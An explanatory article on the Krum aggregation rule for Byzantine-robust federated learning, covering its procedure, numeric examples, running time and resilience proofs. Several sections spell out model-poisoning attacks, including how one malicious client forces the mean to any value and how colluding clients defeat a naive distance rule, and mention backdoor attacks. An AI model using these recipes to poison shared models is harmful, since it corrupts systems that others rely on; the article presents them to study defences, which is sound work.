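# The Krum aggregation rule: choosing one client's update, and what that costs in accuracy

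## What problem was Krum designed to solve?

Krum is an aggregation rule for distributed machine learning, in which many computers train one shared model and a central server combines their updates. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proposed the rule in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* to protect against computers that malfunction or that an attacker controls. The server usually averages the updates. With Krum, it instead keeps only the update that lies closest to its nearest neighbours and drops the rest for that round.

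### One round of training

Much of the later work on Krum concerns federated learning, a form of distributed training in which the data stay with the clients, the machines or organisations that hold them. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, coined the term at Google with phones in mind. Typed messages would be good training data for a keyboard that predicts the next word, but they are private, and few users would want to upload them. Organisations have since adopted the idea too. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, distinguish "cross-device" learning, with up to ten billion phones or sensors, from "cross-silo" learning among some 2 to 100 organisations such as banks or hospitals. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation*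 (2026) cites hospital cases that include marking tumours in medical images, where federated training can come close to the accuracy of a model trained on pooled records.

Training proceeds in rounds. In the template that Avent and colleagues give, each round has five steps:

1. The server selects some clients. A phone usually qualifies only while it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. These clients download the current model, meaning its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), together with a training program.
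3. Each client trains the model on its own data and computes an update.
4. The server aggregates the updates into one.
5. The server applies the result to the shared model, and the next round begins.

Krum changes only step 4, aggregation. In a typical phone application, 50 to 5,000 devices take part in each round and training takes 500 to 10,000 rounds, so any strength or weakness in the aggregation rule affects training many times.

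Blanchard and colleagues wrote for an older setting, distributed stochastic gradient descent (SGD). A gradient is a vector with one entry for each weight in the model, and it points in the direction in which the model's error rises fastest. Gradient descent takes a small step the opposite way, again and again. The method is "stochastic" when a computer estimates the gradient from a random sample of the data, which is much cheaper than going through all of it and also noisier. In the distributed version the server sends out the current weights xₜ, each of n clients ("workers" in that literature) returns a gradient estimate Vᵢ, and the server moves the weights:

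xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − γₜ · F(V₁, …, Vₙ)

Here γₜ is the size of the step and F is the aggregation rule, for which most systems use the mean.

This scheme is a special case of federated learning. McMahan and colleagues point out that if every client takes exactly one gradient step on all its data, the server can either average the gradients and then take the step, or let each client take the step and average the resulting models, with the same result. In the second form, a client can also take many steps before it reports back. This method, called Federated Averaging (FedAvg), reduces communication, which is the scarce resource when the clients are phones, and weights each client in proportion to the number of examples it holds. Under FedAvg, a client in effect sends the change in the model's weights after local training. The server still receives n vectors of equal length and has to produce one.

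### IID and non-IID data

The two settings differ more in their data. In a data centre, an engineer can shuffle the examples and distribute them at random, so that every client holds a fair sample of the whole. Statisticians call such data independent and identically distributed, or IID. Blanchard and colleagues likewise assume that the honest clients' gradient estimates are independent draws from a single distribution whose mean is the true gradient. Under this assumption, honest clients disagree only because of sampling noise.

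Federated learning cannot shuffle data between people's phones, so each client's messages and photographs reflect one user, and some users produce far more of them than others. McMahan and colleagues call the setting non-IID when a client's own error function may be an arbitrarily bad approximation to the error function for everybody's data together. Honest clients can then send different updates because their data differ, and more sampling will not remove the difference. This matters for Krum because it judges updates by distance. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) notes that distance-based rules rely on the honest clients forming a cluster.

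### Byzantine clients

The word "Byzantine" entered computer science with *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982). Lamport wanted a memorable story and a nationality that would offend no reader. In the paper's story, several generals surround a city and must agree on a plan by messenger, though some of them are traitors. The loyal generals follow the agreed procedure, but "the traitors may do anything they wish". A Byzantine fault is therefore one in which the faulty part may do anything, including crash or send plausible but false messages.

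A Byzantine client is one that may send the server any vector at all, whether or not it is hostile. *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning* (Bouhata, Moumen and colleagues, 2022) includes temporary malfunctions that corrupt a machine's internal state among the causes. The conference version of the Krum paper, *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017), lists software bugs, network asynchrony, biases in local datasets, and attackers trying to compromise the whole system. A biased local dataset is a sign that something has gone wrong in a data centre, but in federated learning it may belong to a hospital that has an unusual set of patients and is following the protocol exactly.

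The 2017 work assumes strong attackers. Up to f of the n clients are Byzantine, and they know the server's aggregation rule, see the vectors that honest clients propose, and can coordinate. The server is reliable and treats a missing vector as zero. This setting avoids some of the difficulties of the Byzantine generals problem, because each client makes one submission to one server and cannot send conflicting messages to different recipients. The server must still judge which of the n vectors to trust, without being able to inspect the data behind them or knowing which clients are Byzantine.

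How realistic this assumption is depends on the deployment. Federated clients see the current model because the server sends it to them every round, but an attacker would need further access to see the other clients' updates. The number of clients also matters. A single hijacked phone among hundreds of millions may take part only once, whereas one bad participant in a consortium of ten hospitals can take part in every round. Avent and colleagues therefore think that an adversary with one client may be insignificant in the first case and have an enormous effect in the second. Assuming an all-knowing attacker helps with a proof, because a rule that withstands such an attacker also withstands a weaker one. But the server then guards against an all-knowing attacker in every round, even though it may never face one.

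### Two kinds of attack, and what accuracy measures

Attacks on a shared model are either untargeted or targeted. An untargeted attack aims to make the model bad at everything or to stop training from converging on a useful model. A targeted attack, usually called a backdoor, introduces one specific error and leaves the rest of the model's behaviour intact. Avent and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that learns to label green cars as birds. In one version, attackers add a small visual mark to the training pictures and later put the same mark on any green car they want the model to mislabel. In another version, which Bagdasaryan and colleagues introduced, the model mislabels every green car, even without a mark.

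Main-task accuracy is the share of ordinary test examples that the shared model gets right. An untargeted attack lowers it at once, but a backdoor barely changes it, because a competent attacker takes care not to disturb it. In experiments on aircraft-engine data with four clients, *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) found that every run with a backdoor had an ordinary error close to that of a clean run. The damage showed only in the attack success rate, the share of trigger examples on which the model errs as the attacker intended. For the same reason, *Resilient Federated Chain* (2026) reports separate figures for the main task and the backdoor task. A defence can do well on one and poorly on the other, so a figure for "accuracy under attack" means little unless the reader knows which kind of attack was used.

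Krum's designers were concerned with untargeted attacks, specifically a client that stops training from converging. Avent and colleagues treat Byzantine attacks as the worst case of untargeted attacks. They also warn that defences against untargeted attacks often fail against backdoors, which need fewer clients and are harder to detect. In work by Bhagoji and colleagues, attackers who controlled 10 per cent of the devices could plant a backdoor even though the server ran anomaly detectors.

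### Why averaging fails

The case for a new rule rests on a short lemma in Blanchard and colleagues. Take any aggregation rule that is a linear combination of the updates,

F = λ₁V₁ + λ₂V₂ + … + λₙVₙ

where the λ's are fixed non-zero numbers. The plain mean is the case in which each λ equals 1/n, and a mean weighted by the size of each client's dataset, as in FedAvg, has the same form. Now let client n be Byzantine, and let U be any vector it would like the server to adopt. It sends

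Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ

When the server multiplies this by λₙ and adds the other terms, every honest contribution cancels and F equals U, so one dishonest client is enough, however many clients there are.

Suppose a model has a single weight. Four honest clients send 0.8, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.2, which add up to 4, and a fifth client wants the mean to be −10.

- The fifth client sends 5 × (−10) − 4 = −54.
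- The server computes (4 − 54) / 5 = −10.

The honest clients' updates alone would have averaged 1, but the server takes a step ten times as long in the opposite direction. For a model with millions of weights, the attacker repeats the same calculation for each weight.

A real attacker may lack the exact knowledge of the other updates that the recipe seems to require, but this hardly matters if the attacker only wants to do damage. If the honest updates added up to 4.4, the same −54 would give a mean of −9.92. Any sensible server would throw away −54 when the other numbers are close to 1. This is consistent with the lemma, because a server that throws away suspicious updates is no longer using a linear rule, since the weight an update receives now depends on the update itself. The server also needs a test for what counts as suspicious. Avent and colleagues note that Byzantine clients who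 can see the model or the honest updates may be able to give their own vectors a similar size and spread, so a simple cap on length will not catch them all. Blanchard and colleagues remark that setting the Byzantine client's λ to zero would also solve the problem, but the server does not know which client that is.

None of this is a problem for the mean when every client is honest, and it remains the common choice in systems whose designers do not expect an attack. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* attributes the mean's weakness to the equal weight it gives every submission. Krum instead gives all the weight to one update, which it chooses based on where all the submitted vectors lie.

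### Where Krum came from

Peva Blanchard, El Mahdi El Mhamdi, Rachid Guerraoui and Julien Stainer, then at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne, released the Krum preprint in March 2017 and presented the conference version that December at NIPS, a major machine-learning conference. They argued that Krum was the first algorithm for distributed SGD with a proof of Byzantine resilience. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) still credits it as the first aggregation rule with such guarantees, although some alternatives, such as the geometric median, are decades older as statistical tools. The rule is named after a Bulgarian khan who made war on the Byzantine Empire.

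Krum's four designers knew that it wastes work. If ten clients train for a round, the server keeps one update and discards nine, though usually most or all of those nine came from honest clients. A short section of the preprint describes how the server "could avoid wasting the contribution of the other workers" by selecting several updates and averaging them, an idea later known as Multi-Krum.

In the reviews that NIPS published for *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017), one reviewer asked how much worse Krum's error could get compared with averaging, and whether there was any bound on the difference. Another voted against the paper because Krum performed much worse than averaging in its experiments when no client was Byzantine, and because the reviewer could not think of an application in which a third of the machines would be. Anyone considering Krum faces the same questions about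 how much protection it gives when some clients are Byzantine and how much main-task accuracy it loses, especially when none are.

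## How does Krum choose one update?

Krum scores each update by its distance from the updates nearest to it, then selects the one with the lowest score. It leaves more distant updates out of the score because Byzantine clients can exploit a rule that counts every update.

### The procedure

The server starts with the n updates V₁, …, Vₙ and a number f, the count of Byzantine clients it should tolerate. In the version that Blanchard and colleagues published in 2017, it then takes four steps:

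1. For each pair of updates, the server computes the squared distance ‖Vᵢ − Vⱼ‖². It subtracts one vector from the other entry by entry, squares each difference and adds up the squares.
2. For each update Vᵢ, it sorts the distances to the other n − 1 updates and keeps the n − f − 2 smallest. The updates at those distances are the neighbours of Vᵢ.
3. It adds up the distances it has kept. The sum is the Krum score, s(i) = Σ ‖Vᵢ − Vⱼ‖², where j runs over the neighbours of Vᵢ only.
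4. It returns the update with the lowest score. If several updates share the lowest score, it takes the one whose client has the smallest identifier.

Some papers, including *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021), describe the score as a mean instead of a sum. Krum chooses the same update either way, because every client's sum has the same number of terms.

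The number n − f − 2 is small enough that an honest update's neighbours can all be honest. If f clients are Byzantine, each honest update has n − f − 1 other honest updates to compare with, one more than it needs, so a remote Byzantine update need not enter its score. The number is also large enough that a Byzantine update must have some honest neighbours. At most f − 1 of the other updates are Byzantine, so even if they are all identical to it, at least n − 2f − 1 of its neighbours are honest. A Byzantine update far from the honest ones therefore always has some long distances in its score.

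Krum requires n ≥ 2f + 3, where n is the number of clients and f is the number of Byzantine clients to be tolerated. Blanchard and colleagues write this as 2f + 2 < n. Krum can tolerate one Byzantine client out of five, two out of seven, and 48 out of a hundred. The tolerable share approaches one half as the number of clients grows, but it is well below that when there are few clients.

### Seven clients, two of them Byzantine

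In an example model with a single weight, each update is one number. Five honest clients send 0.5, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, and two Byzantine clients both send −4. With n = 7 and f = 2, each update's score depends on its distances to its three nearest neighbours.

| Client | Update | Three nearest neighbours | Squared distances | Krum score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (honest) | 0.5 | 0.9, 1.0, 1.2 | 0.16 + 0.25 + 0.49 | 0.90 |
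| 2 (honest) | 0.9 | 1.0, 1.2, 0.5 | 0.01 + 0.09 + 0.16 | 0.26 |
| 3 (honest) | 1.0 | 0.9, 1.2, 1.4 | 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.16 | 0.21 |
| 4 (honest) | 1.2 | 1.0, 1.4, 0.9 | 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 5 (honest) | 1.4 | 1.2, 1.0, 0.9 | 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 6 (Byzantine) | −4 | −4, 0.5, 0.9 | 0 + 20.25 + 24.01 | 44.26 |
| 7 (Byzantine) | −4 | −4, 0.5, 0.9 | 0 + 20.25 + 24.01 | 44.26 |

Krum returns 1.2. The honest updates average 1.0, so the server takes a step 20 per cent too long but in the right direction. Averaging all seven updates gives −0.43, which would move the weight the wrong way.

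The two Byzantine clients are at distance zero from each other, but each one's other two neighbours are honest clients more than four units away. Neighbour relations need not be mutual, so 0.5 is a neighbour of −4 even though its own neighbours are all honest. If the Byzantine clients sent −400 instead of −4, the average would fall to about −114, but Krum would still return 1.2 because no honest client's score includes a distance to a Byzantine client.

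In this example, Krum selects 1.2 because it has close neighbours on both sides, even though 1.0 is exactly the honest mean. The honest update 0.5 is not among the nearest neighbours used to score either value. If client 1 had sent 0.1, the honest mean would drop to 0.92, but Krum would still select 1.2. Krum selects from the densest group of updates, which may not be centred on the honest mean.

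### Why distances to all updates will not do

A simpler rule would add up each update's squared distances to all the others and pick the update with the smallest total. Blanchard and colleagues found that this rule tolerates only one Byzantine client, because two can defeat it by working together.

The weakness arises because the mean of a set of vectors has a smaller total squared distance to them than any other point does. An update that equals the mean of everything the server received is therefore certain to be chosen. Byzantine clients can arrange this because they know the honest updates and can shift the mean with their own. In general, f − 1 of the f Byzantine clients send vectors far from the honest updates, which pulls the mean away from them, and the last one sends the resulting mean.

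Suppose the same five honest clients are joined by two Byzantine clients, one sending −17 and the other −2. The seven updates sum to −14, so their mean is −2, the same value the second Byzantine client sent. Its total squared distance to the other six updates is 270.46. The lowest total among the honest updates is 314.21, for 0.5, and the total for 1.0 is 333.46. The simple rule therefore picks −2. The −17 update has a total of 1,845.46, too high to be chosen, and serves only to raise the honest updates' totals.

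Two Byzantine clients working together can make the server adopt any value. If the first sends B, the second must send (5 + B) / 6 to match the mean of all the updates exactly. For example, the server adopts −100 if the first client sends −605 and the second sends −100. A lone Byzantine client cannot do this, because the only value it can send that equals the mean of all the updates, including its own, is the honest mean.

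Krum returns 1.2 against this attack too. The honest scores are the same as in the table, since no honest client has −17 or −2 among its three nearest neighbours. The value −2 scores 6.25 + 8.41 + 9.00 = 23.66, and −17 scores 851.66. A Byzantine client can no longer help an accomplice by sending a remote vector, because that vector doesn't enter any honest client's score. A Byzantine client can still be chosen if it sends a vector close to the honest ones, so the proof of resilience has to bound the harm such a vector can do.

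Blanchard and colleagues also considered a rule based on majorities. The server would examine every possible group of n − f updates and keep the one with the smallest maximum distance between any two members. They regard this rule as more robust to updates far from the rest than the simple distance rule, but it is far too slow. Seven clients with f = 2 form 21 groups, while 50 clients with f = 10 form more than ten billion. Krum combines the two ideas by scoring each update by distance, as the simple rule does, but only against a group about as large as the honest majority.

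### Running time

Krum takes time O(n²(d + log n)), where d is the number of weights in the model. The notation means that, for large n and d, the time grows no faster than a constant multiple of this expression. Blanchard and colleagues derive it one update at a time:

- Computing the squared distances from one update to the others takes time O(n · d), because each distance runs through all d entries.
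- Sorting these distances takes O(n log n).
- Adding up the smallest ones costs no more than computing them did.

The server repeats this for all n updates, which gives the formula. Finding the lowest of the n scores adds only O(n).

Computing the distances takes nearly all of Krum's time. Suppose 100 clients train a model with ten million weights. They form 4,950 pairs, and each pair requires ten million subtractions and squarings, or about 50 billion in total. Sorting 100 lists of 99 numbers takes only tens of thousands of comparisons. The logarithmic factor from sorting therefore hardly matters unless the model is small, and *Brief Announcement*, a summary that Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues published in July 2017, gives the time simply as O(n² · d).

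Averaging the same updates means adding up one billion numbers, so Krum does roughly 50 times as much arithmetic, and the ratio grows with the number of clients. The extra work is tolerable for ten hospitals, which form 45 pairs, but 5,000 phones in one round form about 12.5 million. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) lists the complexity of Krum as O(dn²) and that of the coordinate-wise median, a rival rule that takes the median of each weight separately, as O(dn). The paper also suggests using approximate nearest-neighbour search to speed up a method it introduces, which needs the same neighbour lists as Krum.

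Krum's designers were more concerned with how running time grows with d, the number of dimensions, than with n, the number of participants. An earlier method for getting computers to agree on a vector despite Byzantine participants took O(nᵈ) time. With seven participants and ten dimensions, nᵈ is already about 282 million. Krum's running time grows in proportion to d, so doubling the size of the model doubles the computation.

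### Why formulas differ between papers

Later papers often define Krum with one more neighbour than the 2017 rule. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums*, call their version Krum\* and count the n − f − 1 closest other updates. The server therefore ignores the f updates farthest from each candidate, whereas the 2017 rule ignores f + 1. Allouah and colleagues use the same rule as Krum\* but describe it as counting n − f nearest neighbours, because they include the candidate itself, at distance zero.

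With the extra neighbour, Krum tolerates any f below n/2, whereas the 2017 version required n ≥ 2f + 3. For example, if three honest clients send 0.9, 1.0 and 1.2 and two Byzantine clients both send −4, then n = 5 and f = 2, which fails the 2017 requirement. The 2017 version would count only n − f − 2 = 1 neighbour, so each Byzantine update would score zero because its nearest neighbour is identical, and Krum would choose −4. The later version counts two neighbours, so each Byzantine score must also include the distance to an honest update. This raises the score to 24.01, and Krum chooses 1.0, which scores 0.05.

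The change can also alter the outcome where both versions apply. With the original seven clients, the later version counts four neighbours for each update, and the honest scores become 1.71, 0.51, 0.46, 0.66 and 1.26. The lowest score now belongs to 1.0, whereas the 2017 version chose 1.2. When exactly f Byzantine updates lie far away, the later version compares each honest update with all the other honest ones, so the honest update closest to the honest mean has the lowest score. The 2017 version leaves out the honest update farthest from each candidate, so it tends to favour the densest part of the group. The choice between versions can matter in a federation of seven organisations, but it will seldom matter much with a hundred clients and f = 20, where the later version counts 79 neighbours and the 2017 version counts 78.

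Papers do not always distinguish the two versions. Bareilles and colleagues use the later one, divide each score by n − f, and describe the result as equivalent to the original rule. It would be equivalent if the 2017 definition counted n − f − 1 other updates, but that definition counts n − f − 2. The preprint may have contributed to the confusion. Its introduction refers loosely to a vector's "n − f neighbors", and its proof of the running time adds up n − f − 1 values, which matches the definition only if one of them is the update's zero distance to itself. Readers comparing guarantees should therefore check the neighbour count first. Formulas for the 2017 version tend to have n − 2f − 2 in a denominator where those for the later version have n − 2f. *Cronus* (2019) writes the 2017 count as (1 − ε)n − 2, where ε is the Byzantine share of the clients and εn therefore equals f.

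In all these versions, f is a setting, and the server does not know the true number of Byzantine clients. The documentation for Calicarpa's software implementation, *Krum / Multi-Krum*, describes f as the number of Byzantine gradients "to tolerate". *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) writes the assumed number as f̂ to distinguish it from the true number, f.

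The setting matters even in the small example. With two Byzantine clients at −4, the 2017 version returns the following:

| Assumed f | Neighbours counted | Krum returns | Winning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1.2 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 4 | 1.0 | 0.46 |
| 0 | 5 | 0.5 | 21.96 |

Assuming an f of 1 happens to work well here, because each honest client's four nearest neighbours are exactly the other honest clients. With an f of 0, each honest client's score includes a fifth neighbour, which must be Byzantine. The long distance to −4 outweighs all the others, so Krum chooses the honest update nearest to the attackers. The server cannot assume an f above 2 with seven clients, because an f of 3 would require nine.

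### From gradients to trained weights

The same formula applies when clients train for many local steps, as in FedAvg, and *Cronus* states it for model updates instead of gradients. Clients can send either their new weights or the change from the old ones. The distances are the same either way, because all clients start the round from the same weights, which cancel when the server subtracts one vector from another. If each client takes a single gradient step with the same learning rate, Krum picks the same client as it would from the gradients, because every squared distance is multiplied by the same constant.

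After many training steps, the distances between updates also reflect differences unrelated to honesty. A client with ten times as many examples takes ten times as many steps in one pass through its data, so its update may be far from the others simply because it trained for longer. Clients also drift apart as they train, because from the second step on, each computes its gradients at weights that no other client has. The 2017 analysis assumes that each client sends an unbiased estimate of the gradient at the shared weights, but a client's total change over many steps is no longer such an estimate.

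Adding the chosen update to the old shared weights gives the chosen client's own trained model, so every other client starts the next round from that model. Unlike FedAvg, Krum ignores the size of each client's dataset, so it can choose an update from a hospital with 200 records over one from a hospital with 20,000.

The server also needs access to each update, because the standard algorithm computes distances from the vectors themselves. Averaging needs only the sum, so it works with secure aggregation, a family of cryptographic protocols that reveal the sum of the updates to the server but hide the individual vectors. Krum cannot work from the sum, because sets of updates with the same sum can have different pairwise distances. In principle, the server could run Krum with only the pairwise distances and the selected vector, but a protocol would have to supply the distances without revealing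 the updates.

The other clients can also work out the chosen client's update. They receive the shared model before and after each round, and the difference between the two is that update, multiplied by a step size when the updates are gradients. Under averaging, the difference would give them only the mean of the clients' updates.

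## Why should the chosen update be safe?

Krum does not always pick an honest client's update, and even when it does, Byzantine clients may have influenced the choice. In the earlier example, five honest clients send 0.5, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4. Suppose the two Byzantine clients both send 0.5. Client 1's nearest neighbours are now 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, so its score falls from 0.90 to 0.16. The next lowest score is 0.17, for the update 1.2, so Krum returns 0.5, half the honest mean.

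The attackers cannot push the result below 0.5. If they send values lower than that, at least one honest client has a lower score than either of them, so Krum chooses an honest update. The server's step may be too short, but it still goes in the right direction. The proofs of Krum's safety extend this from single numbers to vectors. Krum can choose a Byzantine update only if it is about as close to the honest updates as they are to one another, so the spread of the honest updates limits the damage.

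### What resilience means

Blanchard and colleagues call the property they want (α, f)-Byzantine resilience. Let G be the common distribution of the honest updates and g its mean, the true gradient. An aggregation rule F is (α, f)-Byzantine resilient, for an angle α of at least 0 and less than 90 degrees, if it meets two conditions whatever up to f Byzantine clients send:

- **Direction:** ⟨E F, g⟩ ≥ (1 − sin α) · ‖g‖² > 0.
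- **Size:** for r = 2, 3 and 4, E‖F‖ʳ is no larger than some linear combination of products of the honest moments E‖G‖ˢ, where the exponents s in each product add up to r.

E is the expected value, the average over the random draws. The angle brackets denote the scalar product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds the results. It is positive when the angle between the vectors is less than 90 degrees, so the direction condition requires the rule's average output to make progress along the true gradient. With α = 0 it must make at least as much progress as the gradient itself would, and with α = 30 degrees at least half as much, because sin 30° = 0.5.

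If Krum's average output is within distance r of g, it lies in a ball of radius r around the tip of the arrow representing g. As long as r < ‖g‖, the angle between the average output and g is at most α, where sin α = r / ‖g‖. If r equals ‖g‖, the ball reaches the arrow's starting point and the average output could be zero. If r is larger, the output could point backwards. To prove the direction condition, it is therefore enough to show that the distance between Krum's average output and g is less than ‖g‖.

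The condition concerns the average because a single round of SGD can go wrong without much harm. Training takes many small steps, and their random errors tend to cancel. But a rule that is right on average could still occasionally return an enormous vector, and one such step could throw the model far off. The size condition prevents this by bounding the output's moments using those of an honest update. These include the fourth moment, which gives great weight to rare, very large values.

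### The 2017 theorem

The theorem needs a measure of how noisy the honest updates are. Blanchard and colleagues write their variance as E‖G − g‖² = dσ², where d is the number of weights. The quantity √d·σ is then the typical distance between an honest update and the true gradient, or the total noise. Krum is (α, f)-Byzantine resilient if n > 2f + 2 and

η(n, f) · √d · σ < ‖g‖

where

η²(n, f) = 2 · [ n − f + ( f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1) ) / (n − 2f − 2) ]

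The angle follows from sin α = η(n, f) · √d · σ / ‖g‖. The noisier the updates are relative to the gradient, the further the attackers may turn the average step.

With 20 clients, 6 of them Byzantine, the fraction is (72 + 468) / 6 = 90, so η² = 2 × (14 + 90) = 208 and η is about 14.4. The true gradient must be more than 14.4 times as long as the typical error in an honest client's estimate of it. With 8 Byzantine clients, the most Krum tolerates among 20, the factor rises to 28.4.

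Clients can reduce the noise by averaging over more examples. A batch of b examples divides σ by √b, so b has to grow with the square of the factor by which σ must shrink. If the gradient from one example has total noise equal to the length of g, each of the 20 clients needs a batch of more than 208 examples.

*Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* states the same requirement in squared form, where η² times the total variance must be smaller than ‖g‖². *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD* (2021) calls this the variance-to-norm condition and stresses that it is sufficient but not necessary, so Krum may work well even where the condition fails. At that time, the literature offered no necessary condition, so researchers had no other theoretical test for this kind of resilience.

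The case without Byzantine clients shows that the condition can be stricter than necessary. With n = 20 and f = 0, η is 6.3, so the theorem requires a gradient 6.3 times as long as the noise. But if the honest noise is symmetric around g, mirroring all the updates around g also mirrors Krum's choice, so Krum's average output is exactly g. The direction condition then holds at any noise level.

### How the proof limits a Byzantine winner

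Blanchard and colleagues compare the winning update with the mean of its honest neighbours. If the winner is honest, the expected squared distance between the two is at most 2dσ². Two independent honest updates have an expected squared distance of exactly 2dσ², since each contributes a variance of dσ², and an update's squared distance from the mean of several others cannot exceed its average squared distance from them.

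A Byzantine winner Bₖ is harder to deal with, because it can follow any distribution and may depend on the honest updates. The argument therefore runs through the scores:

1. Bₖ has won, so its score is no higher than the score of any honest update Vᵢ.
2. At least n − 2f − 2 of its neighbours are honest. Dividing the score by the number of honest neighbours gives a bound on Bₖ's average squared distance from them.
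3. The score of Vᵢ adds up distances to honest neighbours, which the variance controls, and perhaps also distances to Byzantine neighbours. But Vᵢ has f + 1 non-neighbours among the other updates, and at most f of these are Byzantine. At least one honest update therefore lies as far from Vᵢ as any of its neighbours, or farther. The distance from Vᵢ to a Byzantine neighbour cannot exceed this honest-to-honest distance.

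The bound depends only on distances between honest updates. Attackers can submit any vectors they like, but any vector Krum selects lies within a range set by the honest clients. Krum's designers compare this with the median of a list of numbers, which always lies between two honest values when most clients are honest.

The third step accounts for most of the size of η. The distant honest update could be any of n − f − 1 clients, so the proof adds up the expected squared distances to all of them. It also adds up the bounds for all f possible Byzantine winners, although only one update can win. Together with the f possible Byzantine neighbours, this produces the term f²(n − f − 1), which contributes 156 of the 208 in the example with 20 clients. The factor of 14.4 is therefore large mainly because the proof uses loose bounds, and it is not evidence that attackers can cause so large an error.

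The proof also assumes, without justification, that the mean of the winner's honest neighbours has expected value g. Each honest update has expected value g when the client is fixed in advance, but the neighbours are selected for being close to the winner, which can shift their mean. *Phocas* (2018), which introduces another aggregation rule, adds a separate term for this gap and bounds the expected squared distance between Krum's output and g. For 20 clients with 6 Byzantine, its formula gives 444 times the variance of an honest update, compared with 208 in the original. This correction keeps the idea of the proof but would raise the required ratio of gradient to noise from 14.4 to about 21.

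### Why the guarantee runs out late in training

The gradient shrinks as training approaches a minimum, where it is zero. The noise need not shrink with it, because different batches still give different gradients, so the condition η · √d · σ < ‖g‖ may hold at the start of training and fail as the model improves. If the gradient falls to a tenth of its initial length while the noise per example stays the same, the client that needed 208 examples per batch will need 20,800.

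*Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) explains why this matters for any rule that guarantees only a limited distance from the honest mean. Near a minimum, a vector can be close to the gradient and still point the opposite way. If every honest update in the seven-client example drops by 0.9, the honest clients send −0.4, 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.1. If both Byzantine clients send −0.4, Krum returns −0.4. This is 0.5 below the honest mean, as before, but the server now steps in the wrong direction, four times as far as the honest mean would move it.

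*Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019) estimates the ratio of variance to gradient length over the first 100 steps of training, for several batch sizes. It compares these ratios with the upper limits for Multi-Krum and for minimum-diameter averaging, a rule that finds the tightest group of n − f updates. If the ratio exceeds a rule's limit, the rule is no longer guaranteed to withstand an attack, and the limit falls as f grows. The rules are usually more likely to pass this test early in training, because the gradient tends to be longest then.

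The convergence theorem of Blanchard and colleagues has to live with the same difficulty. It concerns a cost function Q, the error that training tries to reduce, and allows Q to have many valleys. Apart from technical conditions on smoothness and moments, it makes three main assumptions:

- The step sizes γₜ shrink at a suitable rate. Their sum must be infinite, so that training can travel any distance, while the sum of their squares must be finite, so that the accumulated noise stays limited. Step sizes proportional to 1/t meet both requirements.
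- Far from the origin the gradient points roughly outwards, so descent brings the weights back.
- At every point x, η(n, f) · √d · σ(x) ≤ ‖∇Q(x)‖ · sin α, where ∇Q(x) is the true gradient and α is a fixed angle below 90 degrees.

Under these assumptions, the gradient converges to zero with probability one. The proof first shows that the weights stay within a bounded region. Each step there lowers the loss Q on average by an amount proportional to γₜ‖∇Q‖², apart from errors of order γₜ². The errors have a finite sum and the loss cannot fall below zero, so the sum of γₜ‖∇Q‖² over all steps is finite. Since the step sizes have an infinite sum, the gradient must tend to zero. The proof relies only on the rule's (α, f)-Byzantine resilience, so it applies to any rule with that property.

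The third assumption is hard to reconcile with the theorem's conclusion, because if the gradient reaches zero, the assumption requires the noise to be zero there too. That can happen when a model fits every training example perfectly, but in general some noise remains. Krum's designers acknowledge this and read the theorem as a weaker claim, that training reaches a region where ‖∇Q‖ ≤ η · √d · σ and the cost landscape is "almost flat". Inside that region, Byzantine clients may use the noise to bias the server's choice, and the theorem does not rule this out.

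The flatness of the region depends on η. With 20 clients and f = 6, the region includes every point where the gradient is up to 14.4 times the total noise, which can be a considerable slope. For a fixed share of Byzantine clients, η grows in proportion to n, so a larger federation gets a weaker guarantee. Blanchard and colleagues left open whether a smaller factor than η would be enough. A small gradient also doesn't guarantee a good model, because it may belong to a poor local minimum or to a saddle point, which is flat but slopes downwards in some directions nearby.

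### A measure that needs no common distribution

The 2017 theorem has nothing to say about hospitals with different patients, because their updates do not share one expected value g. Allouah and colleagues replaced it with a criterion that involves no probability at all. They call a rule F (f, κ)-robust if, for any vectors x₁, …, xₙ and any group S of n − f of them,

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ · Σ_S

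Here x̄_S is the mean of the group S, which stands for the honest clients, and Σ_S is its variance, the average squared distance between its members and x̄_S. The inequality has to hold for every possible group, so it limits the rule's error in every round, whatever the attackers send and however the honest clients got their data. Farhadkhani and colleagues had already used a criterion that does not depend on how the gradients are distributed.

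If a rule satisfies the inequality for one value of κ, it also satisfies it for every larger value, so a published κ may be higher than necessary. Bareilles and colleagues therefore define the robustness coefficient as the smallest κ that works, which equals the largest ratio of squared error to the variance of the honest updates that any set of inputs can produce. In the attack with two updates at 0.5, the five honest updates have a variance of 0.092 and Krum's squared error is 0.25, so its coefficient for n = 7 and f = 2 is at least 0.25 / 0.092, or about 2.7.

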